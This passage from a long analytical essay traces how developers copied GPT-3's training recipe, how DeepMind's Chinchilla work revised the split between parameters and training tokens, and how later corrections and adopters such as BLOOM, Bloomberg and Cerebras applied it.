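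AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up that sells access to language models, copied more of GPT-3's published method. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company used GPT-3's learning rates and batch sizes, and tried to reproduce the structure of GPT-3's training data from public sources. A recent theory put the best depth for a model with 175 billion parameters at about 80 layers, whereas GPT-3 had 96, so AI21 used 76 wider layers, which made text generation up to 23 per cent faster. It also built a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, five times as large as OpenAI's, in which a common phrase can be a single token.

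AI21 then used OpenAI's paid service to compare Jurassic-1 with GPT-3. Each model averaged 66.7 per cent on ten tasks with no worked examples in the prompt. A start-up had matched GPT-3 on these tests about fifteen months after the GPT-3 paper, though it needed more than 800 GPUs for many months. The forum post *New GPT-3 competitor* noted that earlier trends had pointed to a successor at least ten times as large as GPT-3, and that Jurassic-1 was barely larger.

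Inspur, a Chinese server manufacturer, was mainly concerned with training efficiently. In *Yuan 1.0* (2021), Wu, Zhao and colleagues cite Kaplan's paper as confirmation that transformers improve steadily with scale, and call GPT-3 a milestone. They had 2,128 GPUs and believed OpenAI had used a cluster of 10,000. They therefore looked for the model shape that would keep their chips busiest, and chose relatively few, very wide layers, because splitting many layers among groups of chips leaves some chips idle. *YUAN 2.0* (2023), the paper on the successor model, describes the first model's architecture as similar to GPT-3's.

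Microsoft and Nvidia probably had less to learn from GPT-3, because both had already set records for model size. Nvidia had also published its training software, Megatron-LM, in September 2019. AI21, Naver and Meta all built on it, so Nvidia supplied some of the engineering knowledge that OpenAI had withheld.

Meta aimed to replicate GPT-3 and let researchers download the trained parameters. Its team argued that restricted access to large models had held back work on their robustness, bias and toxicity.

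### The same 300 billion tokens

AI21, Naver, DeepMind and Meta trained models with 82 to 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Baidu did the same with ERNIE 3.0 Titan (2021), which the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists with 260 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), however, gives 325 billion tokens for DeepMind's Gopher.

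If these developers had applied Kaplan's rule to their own compute budgets, starting from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, they would have trained HyperCLOVA on about 245 billion tokens, Gopher on 340 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG on 390 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia, which built Megatron-Turing NLG, had the largest budget of the three but used the fewest tokens. Most developers seem instead to have taken their token count from GPT-3 and spent any additional compute on parameters.

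Jurassic-1 is the clearest case of a model matching GPT-3's training in number of tokens rather than amount of text. Both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, but Jurassic-1's larger vocabulary represents the same English text with 28 per cent fewer tokens, so its 300 billion cover nearly 40 per cent more text. If AI21 had been trying to match the amount of text, it would have stopped training earlier.

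A shortage of text does not explain the number either. Naver had collected 561 billion tokens and used little more than half of them. With the same compute, it could have trained a 44-billion-parameter model on the whole collection. Inspur said that its Chinese corpus was large enough to train the biggest Yuan model without repeating any text. It trained that model on 180 billion tokens, fewer than the 300 billion it used for each of two 13-billion-parameter models.

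The number of tokens used to train PanGu-α is uncertain. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), another survey, gives 317 billion. Multiplying the size of each data source in Huawei's paper by the number of passes through it gives a similar total, but the paper's step counts and batch sizes give about 409 billion. The largest model may have processed less text than either figure, because Kim and colleagues described it as still in training and Huawei's few-shot tests covered only two smaller versions.

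Most of these developers therefore adopted both the belief that scale improves models and a division of compute that DeepMind would show in 2022 to be wasteful, with too many parameters and too little text. Zeng and colleagues saw that the loss was still falling when training ended and called their models under-trained. But Kaplan's paper recommended training large models and stopping before the loss levelled off, so a reader of it would not have taken this as a sign of a mistake.

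### How far ahead GPT-3 was

Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities are the fullest attempt to measure what OpenAI's publications changed. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and built a database from papers, his own calculations and correspondence with researchers. The two dates in the table below are documented, but the other figures are his own judgements.

| Quantity | Cottier's estimate | 90 per cent interval |
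|---|---|---|
| From GPT-3's publication until another developer had a better model (Gopher) | 7 months | – |
| From GPT-3's publication to a successful replication (OPT-175B) | 23 months | – |
| How much earlier GPT-3 came than expected | 11 months | 5 to 17 |
| How much knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google | 6 months | 1 to 18 |
| Time to rediscovery if OpenAI had not published | 6 months | 1 to 18 |
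| Share of a replication's compute saved by published hyperparameters | 8% | 1 to 20% |

DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. That interval is a fair measure of how quickly a rival could have reacted to the paper, but it understates how far DeepMind was behind OpenAI. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put DeepMind 14 months behind. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

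The 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B are a poor measure of how hard the work was, because much of that time had passed before Meta began. According to Cottier, Meta's project took about 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published roughly four months after the training ended. He knew of only one other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, by the volunteer research group EleutherAI, which had not succeeded.

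Cottier calculated the figure of 11 months by combining three estimates of when people would have expected a model like GPT-3:

- He extended the past trend in training compute until it reached GPT-3's level, which gave June 2022, 25 months after the paper. He gave this a weight of 30 per cent.
- Models often lay about ten times above that trend, so he also looked for the date at which it reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute. This gave July 2020, a delay of 2 months, with a weight of 50 per cent.
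- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early. He gave these 12 months a weight of 20 per cent.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. The result depends heavily on the weights, because the two estimates based on compute trends differ by almost two years and both fall outside the final interval of 5 to 17 months. Cottier warned that the first method describes average systems rather than the most expensive ones. He read the date for the second estimate off a graph by eye, and the third estimate rests on an offhand remark. He also thought the interval should probably be wider, because the errors in the three estimates are related.

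He shows less of the calculation behind his estimates of the effect on DeepMind and Google and of the time to rediscovery, and both intervals run from one to eighteen months. The rediscovery estimate covers two events, finding the scaling laws and building a model with GPT-3's capabilities. Six months seems too short for building the model. Even with the papers available, the first model known to match GPT-3 took seven months, and its developer had one of the world's largest computing budgets. The estimate is more plausible for the scaling laws alone, which others were already close to finding.

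There is better practical evidence that published hyperparameters saved developers compute. Finding good settings takes a lot of compute because a developer has to test candidates in trial runs. EleutherAI based its settings on GPT-3's because it lacked the resources for such a search with a model of 20 billion parameters, and Cottier guesses that this shortened the project by two weeks. Lieber and colleagues also report using OpenAI's settings. But if the true saving is near 8 per cent, a follower still needed more than nine-tenths of the compute.

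### Conviction, compute and skills

Cottier found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3. In his view, they had not appreciated how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. He found that the main obstacle for nearly everyone else was a lack of compute, followed by a lack of people who knew how to train very large models.

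Branwen had given a similar account in 2020. He wrote that Google's and DeepMind's researchers had the hardware, budgets and people, but that he thought they "lack a vision". He said Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, concentrated on work it could soon use in products, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence from separate algorithms, each of which had to be invented before it could be scaled. In his view, OpenAI could not outspend either of them, so it bet that simple designs would keep improving as they grew.

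Branwen was judging from publications and public remarks, which misled him about DeepMind. He argued that DeepMind and Google did not believe in scaling enough to be preparing a successor to GPT-3 in private. DeepMind began training Gopher the following month and kept it unpublished for a year. His essay is therefore good evidence of how DeepMind looked from outside, but not of what its management had decided by the autumn of 2020.

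EleutherAI's members believed in scaling but had little money. Google lent them chips for free, but not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. The cloud company CoreWeave then provided free GPUs, partly to test its hardware, and in February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, first told Cottier that they would probably have replicated GPT-3 with more GPUs. He later put the chance at 40 to 50 per cent.

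Training costs fell quickly in these two years, but mostly because of better chips. Cottier estimates that compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (90 per cent interval $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B ($1.5 million to $2.3 million), a sevenfold reduction. The Nvidia chips Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as the older ones OpenAI used. If Meta's gain was close to that, published methods and software account for only a small part of the saving.

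A more skilled team could manage with less money for compute. Cottier calculates that a group with about $10 million for compute could afford failed runs and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. A group with $2 million would have to get nearly everything right the first time, which he thinks only the top three to seven laboratories could do. He also estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, Meta would have saved two weeks and EleutherAI, which had fewer engineers, would have saved two months, though EleutherAI would still have lacked the compute to replicate GPT-3.

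### Paper, demonstration or publicity

Other developers could learn from the scaling-laws paper of January 2020, the GPT-3 paper of May, or the examples that spread online once customers gained access in the summer. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and open-source software. Branwen's account is partly consistent with this. He says that researchers showed remarkably little interest in the GPT-3 paper and that the public took notice only when people could try the model.

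Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, gave Cottier the most direct evidence about a leading laboratory. He said that the people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, to use them in research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). "But GPT-3 did add an organizational push," he added.

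By this account, the work began before OpenAI's scaling paper or at about the same time, so that paper cannot have prompted it. GPT-3 seems to have helped a group that already believed in large models get support from the rest of DeepMind. Irving did not make clear whether this help came from the GPT-3 paper, the publicity or private knowledge of GPT-3 before its release. His own move also shows that OpenAI's thinking could reach a rival through people who had experience of it, without any publication. Cottier could not separate these causes either. He ranked publicity first overall but was very uncertain whether it had strongly influenced any particular leading laboratory.

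The GPT-3 paper's influence on the other developers is easier to trace. AI21 used its settings, Naver used its architecture, and Huawei used its method of filtering web pages. They could not have got these details from examples on social media. The details don't explain why the companies decided to pay for their models. On that question, the teams from Huawei, Naver and Inspur all stress GPT-3's ability to do new tasks without further training, and Inspur's team also cites the scaling laws.

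OpenAI's commercial service also influenced other developers. Naver built a tool for trying out prompts that resembled OpenAI's, and AI21 and Inspur offered their models through a similar interface. Search data suggest that publicity about GPT-3 reached the countries where several of these models were built. As a share of all searches, interest in GPT-3 was highest in China, followed by South Korea at about a third of China's level, while the United States ranked 17th. These data do not show that the publicity led any executive to approve a budget.

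The demonstration seems to have mattered most to developers' decision to build, while the paper helped them do it. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb had been that it was possible, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. The comparison with the bomb has limits, since GPT-3's rivals still needed the hardware, but it fits DeepMind and Google, which already had the hardware and everything else they needed.

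### Whether spreading the idea was reckless

Some people who fear advanced AI have accused OpenAI of recklessness. In their view, the idea that larger models would keep becoming more capable was dangerous, and few influential people took it seriously in 2019. They argue that persuading more of them brought more money into the field and started a race, which left less time to learn how to make such systems safe. The harshest critics say it was unethical to do anything that risked convincing others while the idea was still obscure.

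People who defend OpenAI's decision to publish usually argue that silence would have gained little time, because the idea was already visible in Baidu's curves and in the growth of other companies' language models. This argument is stronger for the January paper, which refined a known pattern, than for GPT-3, which gave doubters a reason to act. A company could see the trend without believing in it enough to spend millions of dollars on it. The researcher who told Cottier that GPT-3 had moved other laboratories forward by about a year also said it had not been obvious to everyone that scale was the main ingredient.

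Critics also complain that much of the industry ignored the evidence until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Meta's AI researchers accepted how far scaling might go only then. This weakens the critics' case against the papers, because it means that competitors changed their minds mostly because of a popular product. The complaint is also not quite right about Meta, which had finished its replica of GPT-3 months earlier, although a research team can copy a model without changing its company's views.

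Complete secrecy would have hurt OpenAI. Branwen points out that it had no rich parent company, as DeepMind did, and needed investors and revenue to pay for larger models. A critic could answer that slower growth at OpenAI would have been a good thing.

Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed Gopher's by nine. He thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, though he did not calculate by how much. He considered it plausible that OpenAI had published earlier than it needed to in order to be first, but lacked the evidence to be confident. No other laboratory is known to have had a comparable model until DeepMind completed Gopher in December 2020, though OpenAI could not have known at the time how close its rivals were.

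## DeepMind's Chinchilla correction of 2022

By early 2022, most developers of large models were training them on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. On 29 March, DeepMind published evidence that this wasted compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, and trained a large model called Chinchilla to test this.

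### Three ways to find the best split

The team used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. In one, they trained models of various sizes four times each, for lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and recorded the loss throughout each run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they then found the run with the lowest loss and noted its number of parameters and tokens.

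Another method was to fix the compute budget in advance. For each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the team trained models of different sizes and gave the smaller ones more tokens, so that every run within a budget used the same amount of compute. When the final losses for a budget are plotted against model size, they form a U-shaped curve, because loss rises when a model is too small or is too large for the few tokens the budget leaves it. The lowest point on the curve gives the best model size for that budget.

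The team also fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

This formula has the same form as the one Rosenfeld's group published in 2019. E is the lowest possible loss, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too few tokens.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size at Gopher's compute | Tokens at that size |
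|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Kaplan's rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 480 billion | about 200 billion |

The sizes in the last row are scaled up to Gopher's budget, using Kaplan's exponent, from the 4.68 billion parameters that DeepMind calculated as Kaplan's recommendation for 10²¹ FLOP. DeepMind tested Kaplan's recommendation against its own at 10²¹ FLOP. It trained one model with 4.74 billion parameters and another with 2.80 billion, close to its own estimate of the best size. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

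With ten times the compute, equal growth means making both the model and its training data about 3.2 times as large, whereas Kaplan's rule would put most of the increase into the model. Equal growth also keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters the same at every scale. Based on the training curves, the best amount of text was 8 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters, 205 billion for one with 10 billion and 3.7 trillion for one with 175 billion. Each is 20 or 21 tokens per parameter, which became the rule of thumb. By that rule, the 300 billion tokens that many developers had copied from GPT-3 suited a model of about 15 billion parameters, and a model of GPT-3's size needed 12 times as much text and compute.

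Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment on a different collection of web pages and on code, and found parameter exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. They also found that the best model size grew a little more slowly at the largest budgets, so their rule may still recommend models that are too large.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

For the full-scale test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared it with Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind considers the compute used in the two runs equal. The approximation 6 × parameters × tokens gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, but DeepMind's more exact counts for Gopher are between 5.8 × 10²³ and 6.3 × 10²³.

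| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| BIG-bench: 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% | – |
| TriviaQA: trivia, 64 examples in the prompt | 72.3% | 61.3% | 71.2% |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| HellaSwag: everyday situations | 80.8% | 79.2% | 78.9% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on 58 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. Its MMLU score exceeded the 63.4 per cent that professional forecasters had predicted in 2021 for the best model in June 2023. The gains were largest on tests of knowledge and much smaller on predicting the last word of a passage or answering questions about everyday situations, where all the models scored close together.

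Besides changing the model's size and the amount of data, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with a different optimiser from Gopher's, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training and adjusted the tokenizer. When it tested the new optimiser and the more precise copy on a model with 680 million parameters, the model clearly outperformed one trained with Gopher's set-up. Some of Chinchilla's lead therefore came from better training technique, but DeepMind couldn't say how much because it had only two comparable large runs. Chinchilla may also have seen more of the test material, because it was trained on more than four times as much text. DeepMind therefore put less weight on its language-modelling scores and more on tests such as MMLU. The head-to-head comparison at 10²¹ FLOP is smaller but better controlled, because both models used the same batch size, learning rate and proportions.

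DeepMind did not release the Chinchilla model, but rivals hardly needed it to benefit from the work. They could apply a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter to any model they were planning, without paying for more than 400 experimental runs of their own.

### Why OpenAI's rule differed

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind and Kaplan's team at OpenAI had measured the same thing and got very different results. Hoffmann's team attributed much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan's team used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all its models. When it measured the loss early in a run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been on a schedule that ended at that point. DeepMind found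 that results were noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the training run, and argued that these early measurements had led OpenAI to favour model size over data. It also pointed out that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of its own had more than 500 million.

The schedule mattered little. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result and then changed the method in stages, using over 900 training runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. The table shows their results on one collection of web text.

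| Set-up | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model, with no decay | 0.50 |

Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88. The familiar 0.73 includes a correction for batch size, and Porian's team got 0.72 when it imitated that correction.

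When Kaplan's team counted compute, it left out the model's last layer, which turns internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The omission understates compute by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models in the reproduction and by roughly 90 per cent for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than the ideal training run for many small models. These models needed extra tokens just to get past the warm-up, which exaggerated their need for data and made that need seem to grow slowly with scale. The large fixed batch was also a problem because it gave the smallest models only a few hundred updates.

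If DeepMind's explanation were right, matching the learning-rate decay to each run should have corrected the exponent, but this only moved it from 0.60 to 0.57. Porian and colleagues then reproduced DeepMind's exponent with a constant learning rate. Decay lowered the loss substantially, so developers have good reason to use it, but it hardly affects the best split between parameters and tokens.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They began with DeepMind's loss formula and asked what exponent a researcher would find who left out the embeddings, as OpenAI had, and looked only at models with up to about 1.6 billion parameters. The answer was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with a later correction of them, close to Kaplan's 0.73. For DeepMind's family of models they estimated

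total parameters ≈ n + 47,491 × n^(1/3),

where n is the count without embeddings. At 10 million parameters the embeddings double the total. At 175 billion they add less than 0.2 per cent. As a small model grows, the count without embeddings therefore rises faster than the true size, and anyone who plots that count against compute will think that the best model size rises faster than it does.

Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The exponent was 0.49 both when they trained each model several times with matching decay schedules, as DeepMind had, and when they used no decay.

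Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted, while Porian's team found that the warm-up and the tuning together mattered more. Pearce and Song tried to explain only the corrected exponent of 0.73, whereas Porian's team started from the raw one, which left more to explain. Porian's experiments were also far larger, though still smaller than DeepMind's. Both papers appeared in June 2024 and support equal growth, so developers who had already followed DeepMind's rule had been right to do so, even though DeepMind's explanation for it was mostly wrong.

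### An error in the published formula

DeepMind had made a mistake of its own. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI noticed that its fitted formula disagreed with its two other methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from a chart in the paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

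- Hoffmann: loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28
- Epoch: loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The published formula fitted the recovered data badly, partly because of rounding. Comments in the paper's source file give the data exponent as 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early because DeepMind had averaged the errors over its training runs instead of adding them up, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains why DeepMind reported such a narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required some 600,000 training runs.

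Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The corrected formula recommends about 20, in line with DeepMind's other methods and with Chinchilla itself, so the 20-token rule of thumb still holds. But anyone who followed the published formula would have trained models that were too small on too much text. Besiroglu and colleagues list several studies that had relied on it, including some of Epoch's own.

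Researchers are still looking for a better formula. *Skaling*, a paper from August 2026, proposes one that roughly halves the error of DeepMind's formula within the range of one large set of training runs. The paper reports much less improvement on that set when the two formulas have to predict runs far outside the range.

### What the rule was worth

Either formula can show how much compute OpenAI would have saved had it known the rule when it trained GPT-3. The calculation finds the training run that needs the least compute to reach GPT-3's predicted loss.

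Putting GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens into Hoffmann's published formula gives 0.061 for the parameter term and 0.251 for the data term, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002. Most of the avoidable loss comes from a shortage of text. A run is cheapest for its loss when 0.34 times the parameter term equals 0.28 times the data term. The two terms must still add up to 0.312, so they become 0.141 and 0.171. Solving each for its unknown gives

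N = (406.4 / 0.141)^(1/0.34) ≈ 15 billion parameters,

D = (410.7 / 0.171)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.18 trillion tokens.

The training compute is 6 × N × D, or 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 3.15 × 10²³ for GPT-3 itself. The table repeats the calculation with DeepMind's unrounded constants and with Epoch's.

| | Hoffmann, as published | Hoffmann, unrounded | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's parameter term | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
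| GPT-3's data term | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| GPT-3's predicted loss | 2.002 | 1.976 | 2.009 |
| Parameters in the cheapest run | 15 billion | 20.5 billion | 41 billion |
| Tokens in the cheapest run | 1.18 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.78 trillion |
| Compute in the cheapest run (FLOP) | 1.06 × 10²³ | 1.31 × 10²³ | 1.92 × 10²³ |
| Reduction in compute | 3.0 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

Ben Cottier, working from DeepMind's scaling laws in 2022, also put the saving at roughly threefold. Epoch's correction nearly halves that factor, because it attributes much less of GPT-3's loss to a shortage of text. The corrected figure is more reliable, since Epoch's formula fits the training runs more closely and agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. If GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, as Cottier estimated, the saving would be nearly $5 million under Epoch's formula, compared with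 $8 million under DeepMind's published one.

Developers who had put even more of their compute into parameters stood to gain more. By the same calculation, Epoch's formula gives a saving of 2.0 times for Gopher and 2.9 times for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had the most parameters relative to its training data of the large models. The published formula gives 3.9 and 6.3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares following Kaplan's rule exactly with following Hoffmann's, and finds savings of 1.75 times at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. That paper came out a month before Epoch's correction, so its figures may be too high as well. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain below tenfold across much of the range of compute developers now use.

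A developer could get all of these savings only if it had enough text. OpenAI had prepared about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, but even the corrected formula requires 780 billion, so OpenAI would have had to collect more text or repeat some of what it had.

A model trained with more compute could also outperform one whose compute was better divided between model size and training data. Google announced PaLM soon after the Chinchilla paper. It was trained on 768 billion tokens with about five times Chinchilla's compute, and it beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) calculated in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, a post on DeepMind's website, that the best use of the same compute would have been a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens.

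### Cheaper to run

Smaller models also save money after training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its size. Chinchilla costs about a quarter as much to run as Gopher. The model that matches GPT-3 with the least training compute would use about a twelfth of GPT-3's compute per token by the published formula, and a little under a quarter by Epoch's. It would also need less memory, so a company could serve it on fewer chips.

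For a popular product, the compute saved by running a smaller model can exceed the compute saved in training it. By Epoch's figures, the smaller model saves 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in training and 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP on every token it processes afterwards. The two savings are equal after about 460 billion tokens, roughly one and a half times the number GPT-3 processed in training.

DeepMind's rule minimises only the compute for training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added the cost of serving users to DeepMind's formula and found that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends. The paper relied on DeepMind's faulty published fit, which already leaned towards small models, so its exact model sizes are doubtful. Its general advice to train smaller models when expecting many requests is sound, because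 each extra request adds more to the cost of a large model than to that of a small one.

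## Who changed their training after Chinchilla, 2022–2024

DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper while the research collective BigScience was training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that covers 46 human languages. BigScience changed its training in response before the run finished. Companies that planned their models later could use the paper's rule from the start, though within a year Meta had found a reason to depart from it.

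### BLOOM's extra text

BigScience had 384 Nvidia A100 chips on a French public supercomputer for 18 weeks. Allowing for downtime, it expected to get 4,500 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 23 per cent more than GPT-3 had used. To decide how to split this between parameters and tokens, the team trained small models and fitted its own scaling curve, as *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* describes. The exponent for compute was 0.046, close to Kaplan's 0.050, and according to the curve the best split was 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens.

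BigScience did not go that far because it worried that the rarer languages would get too little text. It decided on 300 to 400 billion tokens, which left room for roughly 160 to 200 billion parameters. It tested designs in that range and picked a fairly shallow one with 176 billion parameters because the chips could process it quickly.

BigScience acknowledged the influence of Hoffmann's result as clearly as any developer has. The result came out too late for the team to change the model's size, but they could still train it for longer. They had about 341 billion tokens of text and had planned to use each only once. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the finished model, they added 25 billion tokens of repeated text "in light of revised scaling laws published during training".

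The extra 25 billion tokens of repeated text raised BLOOM's training data only from 1.9 to 2.1 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's rule of thumb called for about 20, or 3.5 trillion tokens for a model of that size. By Epoch's corrected formula, 25 billion fresh tokens would have lowered BLOOM's loss by about 0.003, and repeated text would probably have helped less. Google had continued training a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM on repeated text, and *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes the gains as small and weaker than those from fresh tokens.

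The extra training also fitted BigScience's earlier plan. For a model of BLOOM's size, 4,500 petaflop/s-days is enough to train on about 368 billion tokens, and BLOOM was trained on 366 billion. The team had set its learning-rate schedule for up to 410 billion tokens in case compute permitted. BigScience might therefore have used its remaining chip time anyway, though without Hoffmann's paper it would have had less reason to train on some of its text twice.

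Under DeepMind's rule, the best use of BigScience's compute was a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens. BigScience wrote that even with hindsight it would have struggled to follow the rule, because it did not have enough good multilingual text. Its whole collection was about a third of the required size.

BigScience also trained five smaller versions of BLOOM on the same 341 billion tokens. The smallest, with 559 million parameters, was trained on 610 tokens per parameter. *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) attributes this to the habit of training models of every size on about 300 billion tokens. That project's more specific complaint was that only about 150 million of the training tokens were in Traditional Chinese, so it trained the BLOOM models further on more Traditional Chinese text.

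### How Bloomberg chose 50 billion parameters

Bloomberg, the financial information company, could apply the rule before it started training. It had 1.3 million hours on A100 chips and about 700 billion tokens of text, much of it financial. *BloombergGPT* (2023) says the company used two of DeepMind's three methods, the training curves and the fixed budgets. It therefore avoided the third, the fitted formula, which DeepMind had published with the wrong constants.

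At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute for a training run depends only on the model's size:

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N².

A model with 50 billion parameters therefore needs a trillion tokens and 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Bloomberg described 50 billion as roughly the optimal size for its budget, so its budget must have been about that large. But it had only 700 billion tokens, and it did not want to repeat any. Training the same model on all of them takes

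6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (700 × 10⁹) = 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP,

or 70 per cent of the budget. Bloomberg wanted to keep about 30 per cent in reserve for failures and restarts, so the numbers fit together well. The company had in fact approached the decision from the side of the data. It looked for the largest model that it could train on all its text without touching the reserve, and the answer happened to lie close to DeepMind's optimum.

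The finished model had 50.6 billion parameters and, according to a talk by Bloomberg (2023), had processed 569 billion tokens, or 11 per parameter. Its final run therefore took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Bloomberg's full compute budget was close to the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. If Bloomberg had imitated GPT-3, it would have built a model with about 175 billion parameters. Bloomberg had never trained a model on this scale before, but it followed the guidance in the Chinchilla paper, which was free to read, and built a model less than a third as large. The smaller model costs less than a third as much to run for each token.

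Bloomberg noted that DeepMind had measured its rule of twenty tokens per parameter with its own tokenizer, and that a token can stand for a different amount of text in another developer's model, as it did in Jurassic-1. Developers following the rule could therefore end up training on slightly different amounts of text per parameter.

Some developers who applied DeepMind's Chinchilla result also used the faulty constants published with it. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling: a replication attempt* mentions that Corrêa and colleagues used them to choose the size and training time of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model.

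### Cerebras copies the ratio, Google repeats the experiment

In August 2021 the American chip company Cerebras unveiled a supercomputer for models with up to 120 trillion parameters. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion, a figure he said he had learned from OpenAI (The Decoder, *OpenAI*, autumn 2021). In March 2023 Cerebras released seven open-weight models, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

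Cerebras trained every model in its Cerebras-GPT series on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) presents the series as both an application of DeepMind's Chinchilla rule and a demonstration of the company's hardware. The largest model was trained on 257 billion tokens and took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifteenth of GPT-3's compute. No other developer followed the ratio so literally. The rule gave Cerebras a recipe for the whole series, so it did not have to search for the right size of each model.

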